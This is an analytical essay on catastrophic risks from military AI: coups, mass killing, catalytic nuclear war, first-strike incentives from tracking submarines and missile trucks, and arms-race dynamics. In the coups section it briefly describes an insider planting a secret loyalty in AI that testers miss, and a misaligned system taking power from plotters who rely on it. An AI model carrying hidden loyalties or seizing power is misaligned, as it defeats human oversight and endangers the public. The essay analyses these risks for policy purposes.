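People who seize power have always needed many others to fight for them and to run the country afterwards, and those people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this check by doing the same work and obeying whoever controls it. They describe three ways to gain or use such obedience: a head of state could order that military AI answer to him personally, an insider at a developer could build in a secret loyalty that testers miss, or a small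 group could keep the most capable systems for itself. Better alignment does not obviously help, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, think many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

The full argument depends on very general AI, but a weaker version does not. Guarding a palace, patrolling streets and firing on crowds are bounded tasks. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controlling the weaponisation of AI, lists target recognition in cluttered surroundings and autonomous navigation among the military capabilities that regulators should watch for in small specialised systems as well as the largest models. However, people would still have to load and repair the drones, and a new regime would need tax officials, engineers and judges. Narrow systems might reduce the number of collaborators from thousands of soldiers to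 a few hundred technicians, but only a much more general AI could replace nearly all the collaborators.

Even a partial reduction in the number of people a plot depends on could make it much more likely to stay secret. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plot. With 1,000 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000, but with 50 people it is about 60%. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because soldiers influence each other and some coups survive a leak.

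Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup. A general system might be able to recognise a coup, but a classifier that picks out armed men cannot tell one from a lawful police operation. States that kept military AI narrow therefore could not use this safeguard and would have to rely on others, such as dividing control of the weapons among several people and agencies.

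Most coups kill far fewer than a million people. One in a nuclear-armed country could be much more dangerous, because rival commanders might fight over the arsenal or the winner might be reckless with it. A coup could be an existential catastrophe if the new rulers extended their control worldwide and nobody could ever remove them. In presenting the report, Davidson rates the danger of AI-enabled coups as comparable in importance to that of AI taking power for itself. That judgement depends mostly on future general systems. The two dangers may also be connected, because, as one commenter under *AI-enabled coups* points out, plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power itself.

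### Mass killing by governments

A government that wants to destroy part of a population has to find its victims and get people to kill them. AI software that matches faces, phones and official records could identify the victims, as identity cards marked with ethnicity did at Rwandan roadblocks in 1994, and armed drones controlled by AI could replace some of the killers.

Historically, neither task seems to have been much of an obstacle. In Rwanda, killers murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days, many with machetes and clubs. In 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse his men from shooting the Jews of Józefów, in Poland. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of some 500 accepted at once. AI would therefore probably add less to mass killing than to a coup, where the plotters need troops to turn on their own state. It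 might matter most to a government whose soldiers would refuse to kill, or one that wanted few witnesses.

Specialised software could also help design chemical weapons. *The LLM Mirage* cites research in which AI for drug discovery generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many missing from official watchlists. But a government would still have to manufacture and spread a new poison, and it could use a known one instead.

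The main limit on the scale of killing is that a government can usually kill only in territory its forces control. Drone swarms would be expensive and hard to deliver elsewhere. Even a massacre of millions might therefore stay within one region and fall short of a global catastrophe.

### Wars that a third party provokes

The actor with the fewest weapons might cause the most deaths by provoking a catalytic war, in which a third party sets off a war between two others. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small nuclear power would deliberately do this to the United States and the Soviet Union. It never happened, and many people thought the idea unworkable. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, acknowledges this in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021), but thinks such a war has become more plausible because the outsider no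 longer needs a nuclear weapon. Breaking into a warning network, planting false data in an intelligence system or spreading disinformation might be enough. AI could make each of these cheaper, and it makes forgeries more convincing.

Johnson gives a real example in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. It is worrying that a minister believed a crude fake, but he responded with a tweet rather than an attack.

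The rest of Johnson's cases are hypothetical. In one, an outsider floods social media during a crisis with fake satellite images of one country's mobile nuclear launchers on the move, and a rival that cannot verify them in time strikes first. In another, the outsider attacks both countries and leads each to blame the other. These scenarios depend on leaders starting a war on unconfirmed evidence, even though a nuclear power has its own intelligence sources. Johnson accepts that software might expose the fake images or that the accused country might privately reassure its rival in time. He also thinks less sophisticated groups probably could not attack warning satellites and radars, though AI may make such attacks easier.

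An outsider who deliberately triggers a false alarm can time it for a crisis, when leaders are most likely to believe it. In the fault tree for inadvertent war, a crisis lasting 13 to 30 days occurs about once in 50 years, so a random false alarm has between a 1 in 1,400 and a 1 in 600 chance of falling during one. Estimates based on accidental alarms could therefore greatly understate the danger of a deliberate one.

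The risk that someone deliberately provokes a nuclear war between two other states is limited mainly by who would want to try. A government that did so could not control the war's size and might suffer from the fallout and famine, and if the plot failed it would have two nuclear-armed enemies. These dangers would not deter a group that wanted the world to end, but such a group would usually have fewer resources than a government. Restrictions on military AI would do little to stop either, because the tools for making forgeries are mostly civilian and general-purpose.

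### Can a lawful government misuse its own weapons?

States are the main actors in most of these cases, so the size of the misuse pathway depends on whether it includes harm by governments. Shah and colleagues define misuse as use that goes against the developer's intent. Their definition would exclude automated nuclear threats and massacres with state-built drones, but would still cover a hacker's abuse of a commercial model.

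*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines misuse much more broadly, as any intentional deployment of AI to cause harm, even if the AI functions exactly as designed. Read literally, this definition would include Estonians who use armed drones against an invading army. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale harms from AI, separates weaponisation by criminals from weaponisation by states, which can happen in war, civil war or law enforcement. This classification covers governments, but it puts invaders and defenders in the same group.

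American courts are hearing a related dispute about whether a developer or a government decides which military uses are off limits. According to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to allow the use of its products for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the defense secretary's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. In November the government asked the full court not to rehear the case, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny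 Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it.

Whichever side wins, the developer's intent is a poor test for catastrophic risk. Anthropic says it refuses autonomous weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough for them, which is a concern about accidents. Other developers may willingly supply an aggressor, and their consent would not make the attack less deadly.

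International law offers a better test of misuse. The United Nations Charter prohibits aggressive war and the Genocide Convention prohibits genocide, however lawfully a government came to power. A lawful government's aggression therefore counts as misuse here, but self-defence does not. If self-defence counted, so would nearly every war in which AI worked properly, and misuse would seem to explain almost everything. It is harder to classify an attack by a government that strikes first because it sincerely believes it is about to lose its nuclear forces. Such an attack may be illegal and deliberate, but if any government in the same position would feel compelled to make it, the cause is also structural.

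## Structural risk: fear of losing nuclear forces to a first strike

In the structural version of the false alarm, Country A made its warning software more sensitive because Country B had become good at finding submarines. B could do this with very narrow software, such as a program that picks a submarine's faint hum out of ocean noise. Another program might search satellite images for trucks that carry missiles. Both could work as intended and still make nuclear war more likely, because a state that can find its rival's weapons may be able to destroy them.

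### When striking first looks better than waiting

A small model shows how tracking changes the incentives. Its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that Country B is wondering in a crisis whether to attack Country A. If B strikes first, it suffers a loss F from whatever A has left to fire back. If B waits, there is a probability p that A attacks, in which case B suffers a loss S. If A does not attack, B loses nothing. B does better by striking first when

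F < p × S

which is the same as saying that p is greater than F/S.

While A's submarines are safe, B gains almost nothing by striking first. Suppose B would lose 100 if A struck first and 95 if B struck first, because A's submarines would destroy most of B's cities in reply. Striking first would then make sense for B only if it were more than 95% sure that A was about to attack. Now suppose B learns to track A's submarines and missile trucks well enough to destroy most of them, which cuts its loss from striking first to 30. Striking first now makes sense if B thinks the chance of an attack is above 30%, although A's intentions have not changed.

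A still cannot disarm B, so it has no more to gain from striking first. But it now has to worry that B will attack on a much weaker suspicion. If A sends its submarines to sea and its trucks out of their garrisons, B may take this as preparation for an attack and raise its estimate of p. Hardly anything A did could have led B to attack when B needed to be 95% sure, but a week of high tension might be enough when B needs to be only 30% sure. The strategist Thomas Schelling called this kind of spiral the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

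The model uses average losses, so it leaves out attitudes to risk. An average loss of 30 could mean a 70% chance of losing nothing and a 30% chance of losing 100, and a leader who dreads the worst outcome would reject that gamble even where the average favours it. B may also suffer losses by waiting. If B is losing a conventional war and would lose 10 even if left alone, the threshold falls from 30% to about 22%. The model also omits B's other choices, such as negotiating or putting its own forces on alert. It doesn't count the people B would kill or the harm that a nuclear winter could do to B itself.

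### How the threatened side responds

A is more likely to change how it keeps its weapons than to wait to see whether B attacks. If A adopts launch on warning and B believes it has, B's loss from striking first rises back towards 95, but false alarms become more dangerous.

A could also disperse its forces or delegate launch authority. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, they still worried about what governments might do to protect their deterrents. Missile trucks that drive faster are harder to hit but have more accidents. Using radios less gives eavesdroppers less to intercept but also reduces leaders' contact with their forces. If lower-ranking officers can launch, an attack on the leadership no longer prevents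 retaliation, but more people can start a war. Britain has long had a mild form of delegation. Its missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response. The commander opens it after concluding that the country has been destroyed.

A small nuclear power could also use its weapons before it loses them. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, describes the view that such states have a reason to "go early and go massively" in a crisis.

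### The case that hidden forces are losing their cover

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known version of this case in 2017. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, describes three ways to protect nuclear weapons: harden them, hide them, or have a lot of them. They think technology is undermining the first two and arms reductions since the Cold War have weakened the third.

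Hardened missile silos have become much easier to destroy. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying one, and by 2017 it had about a 90% chance. If an attacker fired two warheads at each of 200 silos and each warhead's success were independent, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985, compared with about two in 2017. The improvement came mainly from better navigation and guidance, so AI contributed little to it.

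AI can contribute more against hidden weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press point out that the United States has since acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and faster ways to process their data. Winter-Levy accepts that AI is well suited to searching for missile trucks. American agencies probably collect more images and signals than their analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train software on.

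Lieber and Press base their argument about submarines on history, writing that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War. In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for thinking America's own submarines were becoming vulnerable. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because Lieber and Press expect the strongest countries to keep secure forces and weaker ones to struggle. The danger they describe therefore falls mainly on states such as North Korea, and perhaps on China and Russia.

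Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been possible in principle but too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford radar satellites to look for submarines' wakes, laser satellites to detect submarines within about 200 metres of the surface, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Its rival would still pay the old prices for every extra silo or submarine.

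This argument depends on AI that can do the work of engineers across many fields, which is far from narrow. It does show a gap in the proposal to keep military AI narrow, since a country could use only narrow AI in the weapons and sensors it fields and still design them with a very general civilian system. But cheaper engineering cannot change what a sensor can detect. Pimpale notes that the laser satellites would need clear weather and that wakes are visible only in certain conditions.

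### Finding a submarine

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) makes the most detailed opposing case. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mostly by listening. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009. Active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and waits for the echo, still works against a quiet submarine, but the target can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the echo, and can move away.

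Even with better software, there is a tradeoff between missing submarines and raising false alarms. A search program may have to classify a million sounds an hour as either a submarine or noise. If it wrongly reports a submarine once in a million classifications, it will still raise 24 false alarms a day, while the rival may have fewer than ten submarines at sea. A less sensitive program raises fewer false alarms but also misses the faintest targets, which matter most.

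Even a perfect sensor would have trouble with a target that moves, because the submarine can slip into water the searcher has already covered. In the standard formula for a random search, the chance of having found it is

1 − e^(−r)

where r is the time spent searching divided by the time one full sweep of the area would take. Searching for as long as one sweep takes gives a 63% chance of success, and three times as long gives 95%. The chance never reaches 100%. If a rival had six submarines at sea and the searcher were 95% likely to find each one, the chance of finding all six would be only 74%, and the searcher would then have to follow them all without losing any.

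The difficulty of finding submarines also depends on whose they are. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines have to leave from ports close to American allies, so they tend to stay in *bastions*, areas near home that their own ships, aircraft, mines and sensors protect. A bastion is dangerous to enter, although there is less area to search. The main threat to these submarines is the US Navy's attack submarines, which numbered 50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. In a war over Taiwan, commanders would want the attack submarines for many other jobs.

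Stefanick argues that sensors and underwater drones will probably do more to protect missile submarines than to threaten them, because they are easier to install and maintain near home than off a hostile coast. He also finds no evidence that satellite radar can reliably track a submarine that stays deep and slow in the open ocean, which is a problem for Pimpale's plan. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reaches a similar conclusion after examining quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI processing of passive sonar improved detection, and the gain was incremental. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

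Warming oceans may make submarines harder to detect. EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection* describes modelling by NATO scientists in which warmer surface water bends sound downwards and sharply reduces sonar range in areas such as the North Atlantic.

### Hitting a truck that moves

Mobile missiles are easier to see than submarines because they are on land. But an attacker has to know where the truck carrying the missile will be when the warhead arrives, and the truck can drive away in the meantime. A rough calculation shows where AI would make a difference. Suppose a truck travels at 60 kilometres an hour and a nuclear warhead wrecks any truck within 5 kilometres. To be sure of hitting the truck, the attacker has to cover every place it could have reached.

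| Delay between satellite image and explosion | How far the truck could have gone | Warheads needed for one truck |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes (analysts take an hour, the missile flies for 30 minutes) | 90 km | 324 |
| 30 minutes (software finds the truck at once) | 30 km | 36 |
| 10 minutes (software finds it at once, and the missile comes from a nearby submarine) | 10 km | 4 |

These numbers slightly understate the warheads needed because they simply divide one area by another, but they also ignore that heavy trucks mostly keep to roads, which greatly helps the attacker. The pattern therefore matters more than the exact values. Fast image analysis reduces the warheads needed from an absurd number to a very large one, and a short flight time could then make the attack feasible. The defender has cheap countermeasures, however. Trucks that drive twice as fast can reach four times the area,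 and one convincing decoy per truck doubles the number of targets. Crews can also move under thick cloud, or hide in tunnels and under netting.

Technical studies have mostly found that the defender has the advantage. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar satellite system could continuously track China's DF-31 missiles if China took fairly simple countermeasures, though he did not think the missiles were guaranteed to survive an attack by the huge American arsenal. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, found that simple changes in how crews operate could still make mobile missiles survivable. He argued that pessimistic studies had implicitly assumed the crews would operate them badly. That assumption may be right for some countries, since keeping the missile trucks moving is tiring and expensive, and a government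 may not bother until a crisis begins.

### Destroying everything at once

An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to destroy submarines, trucks and silos at nearly the same moment, without having rehearsed. Suppose a rival has 100 missile trucks and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average five trucks would survive, and if each attack were independent, the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 0.6%. In practice the outcomes would be linked, because a tracking method that worked on one truck would probably work on the others. This makes complete success more likely, but it also makes complete failure more likely, for instance if the rival had found a way to fool the method. One missed submarine could be worse than five missed trucks, because a single submarine might, according to Winter-Levy, carry as many as 200 warheads.

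One of the main disagreements is whether a first strike must succeed completely. Most academic theorists think it must, because a country that destroyed 90% of Russia's weapons would still suffer an intolerable disaster from the other 10%. On their view, improvements short of perfection hardly matter. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a 2023 chapter from NIDS, a Japanese defence ministry institute, describes optimists who go further and think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. American governments have long taken a different view, known as *damage limitation*, which holds that losing two cities is far better than losing 20 and that weapons that can make that difference are worth having.

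The illustrative model assumes that damage limitation is worthwhile, because it treats a loss of 30 as much better than a loss of 95. If leaders regard both as the end of their country, F stays close to S and better tracking changes nothing. Nobody knows how a particular leader would view these losses in a crisis. But a threatened government has to plan for a rival that believes in damage limitation, as the United States has said for decades that it does.

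Countermeasures also take time. Winter-Levy stresses that if AI produces a military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt, that state's forces may really be exposed for a time. He cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green suggesting that this happened to Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. The submarines were noisy, and to reach the open Atlantic they had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, the US Navy could never have destroyed the whole Soviet deterrent, and the two countries did not go to war. This offers some reassurance that a temporary advantage need not tempt a state to attack, but a single case cannot show that every such period would pass safely.

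### AI as a fog machine

RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) that AI could help deception at least as much as detection. Most arguments about AI and nuclear forces assume that better AI means better detection. Karadeniz (2025) explains the book's idea of "fog-of-war machines" in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. These machines combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception, and a country might use them to fill an enemy's picture of the battlefield with fake launchers.

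The side hiding its missiles has an advantage in such a contest. Software that recognises missile trucks has to learn from examples, and the trucks' owner controls much of what satellites see in peacetime. The owner could use one kind of netting in peacetime and save another for war. The attacker would not know whether the software could recognise trucks under the new netting until it launched the attack. Stefanick is more cautious about how much AI adds, at least underwater, where a navy can already make a decoy by playing a recording of a submarine through a loudspeaker.

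Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that a lead in superintelligent AI could temporarily make a disarming strike possible. If Geist is right, nuclear deterrence should hold better than they expect. But he also argues that AI could greatly affect stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe. The model suggests one reason. Deception raises B's loss from striking first, because B can no longer trust its map of A's forces, but it also makes it harder for B to judge p, since faked activity at missile bases could look like preparation for an attack.

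### Missile defence, China's arsenal and the end of New START

Missile defence matters here mainly because it could stop missiles that survive a first strike. A country with 40 interceptors would have little hope against 100 missiles, but it might stop most of the five that survived in the earlier example. A rival may therefore see a defensive system as part of a first-strike plan. AI could help by telling warheads from decoys, though the software would again have to learn from tests that the enemy can stage. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A country facing such a system could add decoys or use other means of delivery, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

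A larger arsenal is the simplest protection against being disarmed. CNAS (2022) projected that China, which had about 350 warheads in 2021, would have between 620 and 1,250 by 2030. By 2024, the Pentagon estimated that China already had more than 600. If 5% of its warheads survived an attack, China would have about 17 left from an arsenal of 350, or about 62 from an arsenal of 1,250. Fear of a first strike is a plausible motive for this growth, though not the only one. The growth also gives the United States a reason to build more weapons.

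New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. Its end has mixed effects on the danger of a first strike. More warheads would let an attacker cover more of the places a truck might have reached. In the table's middle case, attacking 100 trucks would take 3,600 warheads, more than twice the treaty's limit. But if the other side also had more warheads, more of them would survive an attack. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that further reductions could be destabilising for this reason. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to deploy more strategic weapons.

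### When belief is enough

The technical evidence favours the view that most major nuclear forces will survive a first strike, but governments do not act on technical evidence alone. Uncertainty restrains an attacker, which needs to be nearly certain of success before it moves. Lalwani illustrates this by imagining an official who tells the president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would probably doubt the claim, and so would have a good reason not to attack. China would need much less certainty to act. If its leaders thought there was even a one in five chance that the system worked, they might well decide to disperse their missiles or prepare to launch on warning.

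Software makes such worries harder to settle. A rival can count satellites and may notice a seabed sensor network, but it cannot see that an intelligence agency has found a better way to analyse data the agency already had. Winter-Levy warns that such a breakthrough could leave the other side unaware that it needs to adapt. A government that has made no breakthrough also has no obvious way to prove it.

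Many public claims could make governments and the press worry that submarines are becoming more vulnerable. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a Chinese programme to link sensors from the seabed to space. Chinese state media presented joint exercises with Russia in August 2025 as a way to leave deep-diving submarines with nowhere to hide. Michael Horowitz told a US commission on China that the country's undersea expansion was an effort to undermine American superiority in that domain (Horowitz, 2026). The headline of The Guardian's *Billion-dollar coffins?* (2025) suggested that new technology could make the oceans transparent and leave Australia's planned submarines vulnerable. A cautious admiral might ask for countermeasures in response to such claims, even though none of them shows that anyone can track missile submarines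 in the open ocean.

Pimpale expects beliefs about AI to affect policy before anyone builds the systems he describes. Governments that think their deterrents are in danger will have reasons to expand their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions, rely more on launch on warning and target their rivals' satellites and chip factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a government also has a motive to start a preventive war if it believes that its rival is about to build AI powerful enough to dominate every other country, whether or not the AI would really have that power.

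False confidence among the attacker's leaders would be worse. Suppose B's software wrongly reports that it has found nearly all of A's weapons, so B's leaders put their loss from striking first at 30 when it is really 95. They would attack at a level of suspicion that should have made them wait, and A would retaliate with the weapons B had missed. The president's doubts in Lalwani's example are a safeguard against this, but automation bias could weaken them.

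Reassurance therefore has to be visible, and it tends to require a military sacrifice. *Arms Control Today* urges the nuclear powers to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, but a country that fears losing its missile submarines and missile trucks will be the most reluctant to do so. The country tracking them can do more. Stefanick quotes advice that the United States might limit its operations against Chinese missile submarines to reduce the risk of nuclear escalation. China could observe that restraint to some extent, whereas it cannot observe restraint in software. But the American submarines that would stay away also hunt China's attack submarines in the same waters, so the US Navy would give up part of its advantage in a conventional war.

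## Structural risk: competition that trades safety for speed

A government deciding how long to test military AI may deploy a system it knows to be unsafe, because it keeps the whole gain in speed from fielding the system early but shares the added risk of war with other countries. A navy faces the same problem when it decides whether to stop following its rival's missile submarines. It alone would give up an advantage, while both countries and their neighbours would benefit from a lower risk of war.

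Suppose Country A and Country B can each field new targeting software now or test it for another year. If only one goes early, it gains 5 and the other loses 5. If both do, the advantages cancel out. Each early system also adds one percentage point to the chance of a war in which each country would lose 200, so it adds an expected loss of 2 for each country. If B waits, A gains 3 by going early and nothing by waiting. If B goes early, A loses 4 by also going early and 7 by waiting. Each country therefore does better by going early whatever the other does, but when both go early, each loses 4, and they would have lost nothing if both had waited. A would do better by waiting only if each early system added more than 2.5 percentage points to the chance of war, because A's own expected loss from fielding its system early would then exceed its gain.

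Bob Work, whose remark about machine speed Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, was more reluctant than Country A, because he expected the United States to build autonomous weapons only in response to a rival's. To represent that view, suppose going first gains only 1, while coming second still loses 5. A would now prefer to wait if B waits. But A has to choose before it knows what B will do, and it does better by going early if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that B will. Two governments that share Work's reluctance could both field unsafe systems because neither was sure the other would wait.

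### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race among any number of teams to build the first very powerful AI. They write that the model can also apply to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more winning depends on skill rather than on skipping precautions.

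The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

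s = μ / (e × n)

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. Disaster therefore becomes more likely as the number of rivals or their enmity grows, and less likely as skill matters more.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90%. If the lead is at least e, the leader takes every precaution. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ arbitrarily set to 2.

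| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information about capabilities increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows its lead is small has to cut precautions to keep it. But extra rivals do not always increase the danger. When capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

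### How well the model fits armed forces

Some of these assumptions fit military procurement. Precautions take time, no regulator can impose them on rival states, and a government that considers defeat as bad as nuclear war has an enmity of 1 in the model. The assumption of a single finish line fits less well, because armed forces buy software every year and a country that fields a good drone classifier two years late usually loses little more than an advantage. A system that might make a disarming first strike possible would be closer to the model's single large prize.

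The model also treats safety purely as a delay. In practice, an unreliable weapon is less useful in battle and often harms its own side first, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003, so commanders have their own reasons to test. Those reasons are weaker for faults that appear only against a real enemy, such as two fleets' defensive rules triggering each other. In the model only the winner builds a system, but every country in a military competition fields its own, so the model understates the risk. If two countries each accept an independent 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%.

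In *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia recommends openness between armed forces. She argues that secrecy makes governments assume the worst about each other and that competition may lead them to deploy systems before testing them enough. The model's finding that information can be harmful does not necessarily count against her recommendation. Teams in the model that know nothing about their rivals make unbiased guesses about them, while a defence ministry with poor intelligence may well overestimate its rivals. The harmful information in the model is also about capability, and a government could show its rivals how it tests its systems without revealing how good they are.

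### Wars that cost fewer soldiers

Competition can also make war more likely even when the weapons work perfectly. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) argues that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a war, because fewer of the attacker's own people die. A strong country could then invade a weak one with less opposition at home. Small clashes between strong countries could also become more common, and any of them might escalate. Better engineering would not reduce this risk, since more capable weapons replace more soldiers. The argument does not depend on superhuman AI, and it holds even under the paper's generous assumption that autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers do.

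The paper bases its argument on political incentives and does not measure the effect. Remotely piloted drones, which also keep soldiers out of danger, provide some evidence. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 563 American strikes, mostly by drones, in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under Barack Obama, compared with 57 under George W. Bush. This fits the theory, but Obama also had far more drones available, and nobody knows how often he would have sent pilots or troops instead. Few of these strikes risked a war between major powers.

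In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, national security professionals were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, but they also retaliated less when an opponent shot a drone down. Similarly, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

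The total risk therefore depends on the number of clashes multiplied by the chance that each one escalates. If machines triple the number of clashes, the risk rises by half if they also halve that chance, but falls by a quarter if they cut it to a quarter of its original level. Lin-Greenberg's games support both the increase in clashes and the drop in the chance of escalation, but cannot show which is larger in the real world. People made the decisions in those games, so they provide little evidence about escalation at machine speed.

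Recent wars cast doubt on the idea that machines let countries fight large wars with few casualties. Azerbaijan's drones helped it win a six-week war in 2020, but about 2,900 of its soldiers died. Russia and Ukraine have both used enormous numbers of drones and still suffered huge casualties, which have not led the Russian government to stop. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could reply that these drones fought alongside human armies and that a mostly robotic army would be different. They want governments to keep a meaningful human presence wherever autonomous weapons fight, which would preserve some of the political pressure against war. For now the argument is most convincing for a democracy that attacks a much weaker opponent, and such a war is unlikely to become a global catastrophe.

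### "Speed wins"

The clearest official case for trading safety for speed is a strategy memo of 9 January 2026 from the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War (Department of War, 2026). In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The memo does not define that term, which might mean AI that pursues the wrong goals or, more loosely, AI that does not behave as intended.

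The memo calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, and it creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. One of its seven leading projects will develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The memo requires measurements of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but its public text does not require a comparable count of failures. The public text also does not mention nuclear weapons, which is consistent with Scharre and Depp's judgement that nuclear AI is a low priority at the Pentagon.

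The department had already cut staff at the office that independently checks new weapons. Congress created this office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed in combat or in tests. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo of 27 May, ordered a reduction to 30 civilian posts. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, shows that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts that May, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The number of weapons programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in the 2025 fiscal year, for several reasons.

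A letter of August 2026 from members of the congressional armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), quotes the auditors' finding that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Some of the remaining staff told the auditors that they now oversaw more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. Only 15 of about 110 fast-track development efforts were under the office's oversight in February 2026. (The letter says the office began with 126 civilian posts, which does not match the auditors' table.)

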